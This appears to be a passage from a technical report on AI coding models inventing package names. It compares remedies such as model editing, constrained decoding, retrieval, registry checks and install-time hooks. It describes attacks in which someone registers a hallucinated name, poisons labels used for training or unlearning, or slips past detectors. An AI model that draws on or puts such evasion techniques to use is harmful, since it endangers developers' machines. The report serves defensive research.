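An agent can make more errors than another and recover from a smaller share of them, yet succeed more often. In *LH-Bench*, Codex with GPT-5.2 made about 8.0 errors per run, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro made 5.5, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 made 4.8. Codex had the highest recovery rate, at 74.0%, and Gemini CLI had the lowest, at 63.6%, but only Gemini CLI deployed a working result in every run.

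The OpenAgent results hint at the same pattern in training. Dividing a renamed tool's published error rate by the published ratio of that rate to the original gives the error rate before renaming. For the adult ticket-price tool, the original rate works out to 4% to 10% for the reinforcement-learning agent and 0.3% to 0.5% for the fine-tuned one, even though the reinforcement-learning agent was more accurate overall. Another table in the paper implies that the reinforcement-learning agent made no errors with this tool, so the comparison is only suggestive.

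Many mistaken calls waste only time and money if the agent repairs them. But if the agent installs a malicious package, the repair can come too late, because the installation may already have run the attacker's code.

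## Tests of ways to stop invented names before they are used

Developers can try to stop an invented name by changing the model's weights, limiting what it can write, checking its answer, or blocking the installation. Most tests of the first two approaches use small open models, because commercial services rarely give outsiders access to a model's weights or its full probabilities for each next word.

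### Changing the model's weights

The simplest way to change the weights is to fine-tune the model on answers that name only real packages. Spracklen and colleagues did this with two models. According to *PackMonitor*, the share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. But both models became much worse at programming, with scores on the HumanEval benchmark falling from 72.6% to 45.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 18.3% to 4.3% for CodeLlama.

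Model editing changes a much smaller part of the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, tested a method called BOUND on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first looked for requests that reliably caused trouble, by sending each one five times and keeping those where more than half the answers contained an invented package. They then edited each model in three steps:

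1. They calculated how strongly the model favored the invented names over the real ones at the start of its answer.
2. They found the five weight matrices with the most influence on that preference.
3. They added small trainable adapters to those matrices and trained only the adapters, using 50 requests at a time.

The training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}}+0.15\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}}+0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

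The first loss shrinks as the real names become more probable. The second is the average of −log(1 − *p*) over the invented names, where *p* is the probability that the model writes the name. A name therefore adds a lot to this loss if the model strongly favors it, and close to nothing if the model would almost never write it. The third penalizes changes to the model's other predictions.

The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented, averaged over the three models.

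| Task | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending packages, requests used for editing | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| Recommending packages, new requests | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| Writing `pip install` commands | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Writing programs | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The starting rates are high because of how Liu and colleagues chose the requests. The effect clearly carried over to new requests for recommendations, but much less to programs. Part of the reason may be that, to measure the effect on programs, the researchers asked the unedited model to turn imports into package names, and that model could invent names of its own.

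The method needed the loss for real names, because without it only 15% of answers still contained any real package, even though the share of invented names fell to about 3%. The full method had little effect on HumanEval scores, and each edit took less than two minutes.

For this training, the researchers count a name as real if it exists on PyPI, even if it is the wrong package for the task. When asked for packages to work with software from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting center, Llama 3.1 suggested `iris`, which they count as valid. The well-known weather-data library Iris is packaged as `scitools-iris`, so `iris` is probably the wrong package. Training on this answer would make the model more likely to suggest `iris`.

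Attackers can also corrupt this kind of training. Suppose a model often invents a certain name, an attacker registers it, and a developer then labels the model's answers by checking names against the live registry. The check finds the attacker's package, so the developer labels the name as real and the training reinforces it. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing unwanted outputs, has a similar weakness if the list of unwanted names comes from the same kind of check, because the list will leave out the attacker's name and the model won't unlearn it.

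Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by counting a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training cutoff, so a name that an attacker registers later still counts as invented. The rule doesn't help with malicious packages from before the cutoff, such as those that use names an older model invented. It also treats every genuine package first published after the cutoff as invented, so the training could discourage the model from using new libraries.

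### Limiting what the model can write

Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the model chooses the next one. *PackMonitor* does this with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. When it detects `pip install` inside a code block, it allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on the list, and it leaves the rest of the answer unaffected.

In the paper's example, a model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, wants to write `google-protobuf`. The import path is `google.protobuf`, but the package name is `protobuf`. Suppose the list contains only `protobuf`, `google-auth` and `google-cloud-storage`:

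| Written so far | Token the model prefers | Tokens the list allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `google` | `google`, `proto` | The model writes `google` |
| `google` | `-` | `-` | The model writes `-` |
| `google-` | `proto` | `auth`, `cloud` | The system blocks `proto` |

Constrained decoding stops the model from inventing a name, but the model can't go back and write `protobuf`. It has to finish with `google-auth` or `google-cloud-storage`, which are real packages for other purposes, so the invented name can become a wrong one that installs without an error.

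In tests on five open models, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages named without the system were invented. None were invented with it, because the model cannot finish a name that isn't on the list. Answers took 7% to 28% longer with the system. HumanEval scores did not change, but this is weak evidence against side effects because the tasks don't call for install commands. CodeLlama named 1,514 packages with the system and 1,004 without it, which may be a side effect. The researchers did not measure how many of the packages suited the task.

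The guarantee covers only package names that come after `pip install`. A model can still put an invented name in a requirements file or a Dockerfile. A malicious package also passes if its name was on PyPI when the researchers made the list. A company could avoid that by using a list of packages it has approved. The researchers did not test the system in a coding agent.

The same technique can enforce a tool's schema. For example, the `create_calendar` tool described earlier accepts only `summary` and `timeZone`. When the model is about to write a field name, the decoder allows only those two, so the model cannot write `title` or `visibility`. This worked for web requests in tests by Maninger and colleagues.

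Parameter values are harder to constrain. If `timeZone` accepts any text, the model can write a time zone that does not exist. A schema that lists the permitted time zones prevents that, but the model can still choose New York for a user in Los Angeles. If the task calls for a private calendar, the model might also write "Example Calendar (private)" as the title. That request is valid but leaves the calendar's privacy setting unchanged. An invented package name inside a terminal command would also pass the check, as it would with the schema check in Gecko.

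### Prompts and decoding methods

Djire and colleagues compared seven remedies that do not change the model's weights. With each remedy, they asked eight small models to recommend packages for the same tasks. The table shows the Python results, and its last column is the simple average of the eight models' published rates.

| Method | What it does | Packages named | Published invention rate | Average of the eight models |
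|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Uses ordinary random sampling | 79,965 | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| Retrieval | Adds registry information about five packages to the prompt | 59,910 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Self-refinement | Has the model criticize and revise its answer | 39,465 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most likely token | 47,796 | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| Nudging | Uses another model's tokens when the first is unsure | 17,628 | 21.3% | 18.9% |
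| Contrastive decoding | Favors tokens that a larger model finds more likely than a smaller one does | 24,489 | 26.7% | 24.4% |
| Selective layer contrast (ALCD) | Applies DoLa only to some tokens | 49,257 | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Layer contrast (DoLa) | Favors tokens that become more likely in the model's later layers | 51,540 | 32.3% | 32.3% |

The published rates are not entirely comparable. The 24.7% rate without a remedy is the share of all package mentions that were invented, so models that list more packages count for more. The rates for retrieval and DoLa match the simple average, which counts every model equally. On that average, retrieval still cut the rate by about half, from 22.2% to 11.5%.

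The number of packages also varies widely between methods. A method can lower the overall rate by making a model with a high rate list fewer packages, even if each name is as unreliable as before. Some of the difference may come from missing answers, since the published averages imply about 3,000 answers for some models and 1,500 for others.

DoLa's poor result comes entirely from the two DeepSeek models. Their rates of invented packages rose from 35.6% to 87.3% and from 12.6% to 79.2%, while the average for the other six models fell from 21.6% to 15.3%. Every model ran with the same DoLa settings, which may not have suited the DeepSeek models. The table is therefore weak evidence that DoLa generally makes models invent more packages.

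Retrieval helped every model in Python and Ruby, and every model except Mistral 7B in Rust. In JavaScript, it made seven of the eight models worse and raised the average rate of invented names by 12.7 percentage points. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the npm search index or its settings. The tasks probably suited retrieval, because a language model had written each one from the description of a real package in the same registry, so results for other tasks could be worse. In *PackMonitor*'s tests, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate only from 8.4% to 5.8% and left Qwen2.5-Coder's at about 3.3%.

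When Djire and colleagues asked for complete programs, the more elaborate decoding methods also often introduced syntax errors. With nudging, 29% of the larger DeepSeek model's Rust programs could not be parsed. The researchers found that greedy decoding best balanced avoiding invented packages with recommending useful ones, but they do not appear to have included retrieval in that comparison.

They also tested requests that told the model to install and use a nonexistent package. Without a remedy, 77.2% of Gemma 3 4B's mentions of Python packages were of invented ones, compared with 12.1% for ordinary requests. Retrieval lowered the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-refinement worked better, lowering the rate from 71.4% to 32.5%, while retrieval lowered it only to 60.8%. The other methods usually failed because they change how the model chooses words but give it no new information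 about whether the package exists, and the user's request makes the false name more likely.

### Checking the finished answer

The simplest check after the model has answered is to look up each package in the registry. Raj and Sahu's detector does this first, and flags any name missing from PyPI unless a table of 24 common import names matches it to a package with a different name. If the package exists, a classifier then examines its name, its number of maintainers, and whether it links to GitHub.

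This order explains why the detector so often flagged well-known import names. `cv2` is the import name of `opencv-python`. If the detector checked its table first, an attacker could register `cv2` and the detector would accept the name without examining the attacker's package. Raj and Sahu therefore use the table only when PyPI has no package with that name. PyPI does have a package called `pil`, so the detector did not use the table to connect the name with Pillow, and the classifier flagged it 36 times.

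The whole pipeline produced code without flagged packages for 228 of 300 requests:

| Stage | Requests it handled | Answers without flagged packages |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 300 | 186 |
| Second attempt by the same model | 114 | 28 |
| A larger model from the same family | 85 | 14 |

The larger model probably helped so little because the two models often invented the same names. Raj and Sahu suggest using a model from a different family, but did not test one. Better text processing made a bigger difference. An early version of the detector mistook words such as "github" in ordinary sentences for package names, and the first model failed on 79% of requests. Correcting the extraction and adding the table reduced that to about 30%, although the two figures come from sets of requests that only partly overlapped.

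The classifier may add little over a simple rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. The classifier relied mostly on those two features, and the rule did just as well in the tests. But the tests contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model, so they could not have revealed small differences. PyPI's public interface usually leaves out the number of maintainers, so in real use the rule would often depend on the GitHub link alone. An attacker could get past the rule by adding such a link, a case the researchers did not test.

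Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each warning a probability instead of a simple yes or no. A name missing from PyPI starts at 98%. A package that is less than 180 days old and lists no author starts at 30%, based on the researchers' judgment. The estimate then changes as people investigate the warnings. If they confirm *s* warnings of this second kind and reject *f*, the probability becomes

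$$\frac{3+s}{10+s+f}$$

The score falls from 30% to 27% after one rejected warning, and to 10% after twenty. A company could block anything that scores above 90% and have a person review warnings that score above 20%.

The researchers tested the new check on 1,734 programs from six models. On ordinary programming tasks, the models invented almost no packages. On prompts that asked for obscure or invented libraries by name, the check raised ten warnings that a registry lookup would not have raised, all about two packages. Six were for `pyzenith`, which all six models imported because the prompt told them to.

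Hillah and colleagues report a statistically significant difference from a registry lookup (*p* = 0.002), but the calculation treats the ten warnings as independent although they came from only two packages. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious. Their test counted every package on PyPI as real, so the extra warnings could only count as false alarms. The test shows that the check flags unusual packages, but not whether it finds attacks.

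### Stopping the installation

A check can also run when an agent tries to add a package to a project. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a program that inspects changes to manifests, the files that list a project's dependencies. It looks up every package and blocks the change if a package does not exist or if the manifest rules out its latest version. The agent then gets a message explaining what to fix. In the paper's example, an agent tries to list `numpyfast` and is asked to use a real package instead.

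Sharma and colleagues measured only outdated versions and did not count invented names, so their experiment does not show how well the program stops them. Two coding agents worked on 60 tasks in six ecosystems, with three runs of each task. Without the check, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it added the expected package, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With the check, 93% of Claude Code's runs and 96% of OpenCode's runs that began with an outdated version ended with the latest one.

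The program also allows install commands that don't specify a version, because the installer will fetch the latest one. `pip install numpyfast` would therefore apparently pass, even though the same name in a manifest would not.

Requiring the latest version can also cause errors. An agent might choose pandas 1.5 because its code uses `DataFrame.append`, which pandas 2.0 removed. If the check forces an upgrade, the code will call a method that no longer exists.

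It also conflicts with another safeguard, waiting before installing anything new, which gives other people time to discover malware in a new package or release. The hook that Bagmar and Saraf built for Claude Code blocks packages less than 30 days old. Sharma and colleagues point out that delays also keep projects on versions with known flaws for longer. A project could apply the delay only to packages it has never used before and still install security updates quickly.

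An attacker can also wait out the delay. `pyzenith` was about five months old when Hillah and colleagues checked it, so a 30-day delay would not have blocked it. A delay helps only if someone finds the problem before it ends, and perhaps nobody will look closely at a package that has no users yet.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum of each package's contents. If an agent adds a name to an npm project's manifest but not to its lockfile, `npm ci` stops with an error. This protects colleagues and build servers from an unexpected package. It doesn't protect the machine where the agent first runs `npm install`, because that command downloads the package and adds it to the lockfile. Later installs from that lockfile will include the same package.

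Registries can protect everyone at once by blocking the registration of certain invented names. Churilov's exchange with PyPI showed that PyPI's existing rules still left 41 of the Python names invented by all five models open to registration. A registry could block those names, but new models and new prompts will produce others. It would also have to decide what to do when someone wants a blocked name for a genuine project.

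### Why existence checks weaken after registration

Suppose a model mentions packages 1,000 times, and 40 of those mentions name packages that don't exist. Ten of the 40 use the same invented name, and an attacker registers it.

| | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Invented mentions | 40 | 40 |
| Mentions the existence check catches | 40 | 30 |
| Mentions it misses | 0 | 10 |
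| Apparent invention rate | 4% | 3% |
| Mentions that lead to the attacker's package | 0 | 10 |

The check still catches three quarters of the invented names, but none of the dangerous ones. The model also appears to have improved, although its answers are the same.

The check adds almost no security to a direct installation, because pip performs the same lookup and fails if the package does not exist. It is more useful before a name is added to a file that other people will copy. A check in October 2025 would have flagged `react-codeshift` before the instructions containing it spread to 237 repositories.

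A package's creation date is better evidence. If a model writes a name from memory and the package was created after the model's training cutoff, the model probably guessed the name. Liu and colleagues use this rule to label their training data, and a checker could apply it before each installation. The checker would need an exception for new packages that the agent found in current documentation, and it would miss names that an attacker registered before the cutoff.

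### What each remedy catches

The table compares the remedies on the five kinds of wrong name listed at the beginning of the report. Jain and colleagues tested documentation retrieval on cloud functions, but it can also help with outdated functions and invented parameters. Preference training targets missing tools.

| Remedy | Never existed | Real, but something else | Removed or outdated | Not available to the agent | Invented parameter |
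|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model editing | Fewer invented packages | No | No | No | No |
| Limiting tokens to listed packages | Yes, after `pip install` | No | No | No | No |
| Enforcing a tool's schema | Yes, for tools | No | Yes, if the schema is current | Yes, but the agent may misuse another tool | Yes |
| Retrieving package information | Fewer, except in JavaScript | Not measured | No | No | No |
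| Existence check | Yes, until someone registers the name | No | No | No | No |
| Checking package metadata | Some registered names | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Manifest check | Yes, in manifests, until someone registers the name | No | Outdated package versions only | No | No |
| Delay for new packages | Recently registered names | Only if the package is new | No | No | No |
| Lockfile | Only names missing from the lockfile | Only names missing from the lockfile | Can keep an older version that still works | No | No |
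| Prohibited names | Only listed names | No | No | No | No |

None of these remedies reliably catches a real package that is the wrong one, such as `serial` in place of `pyserial`. A checker could download the package in prebuilt form, to avoid running its code, and look for the modules and functions that the agent's program uses. This would expose the unrelated `serial` package if it lacks the functions for serial ports, but it wouldn't catch a hostile copy of `pyserial` that has them.
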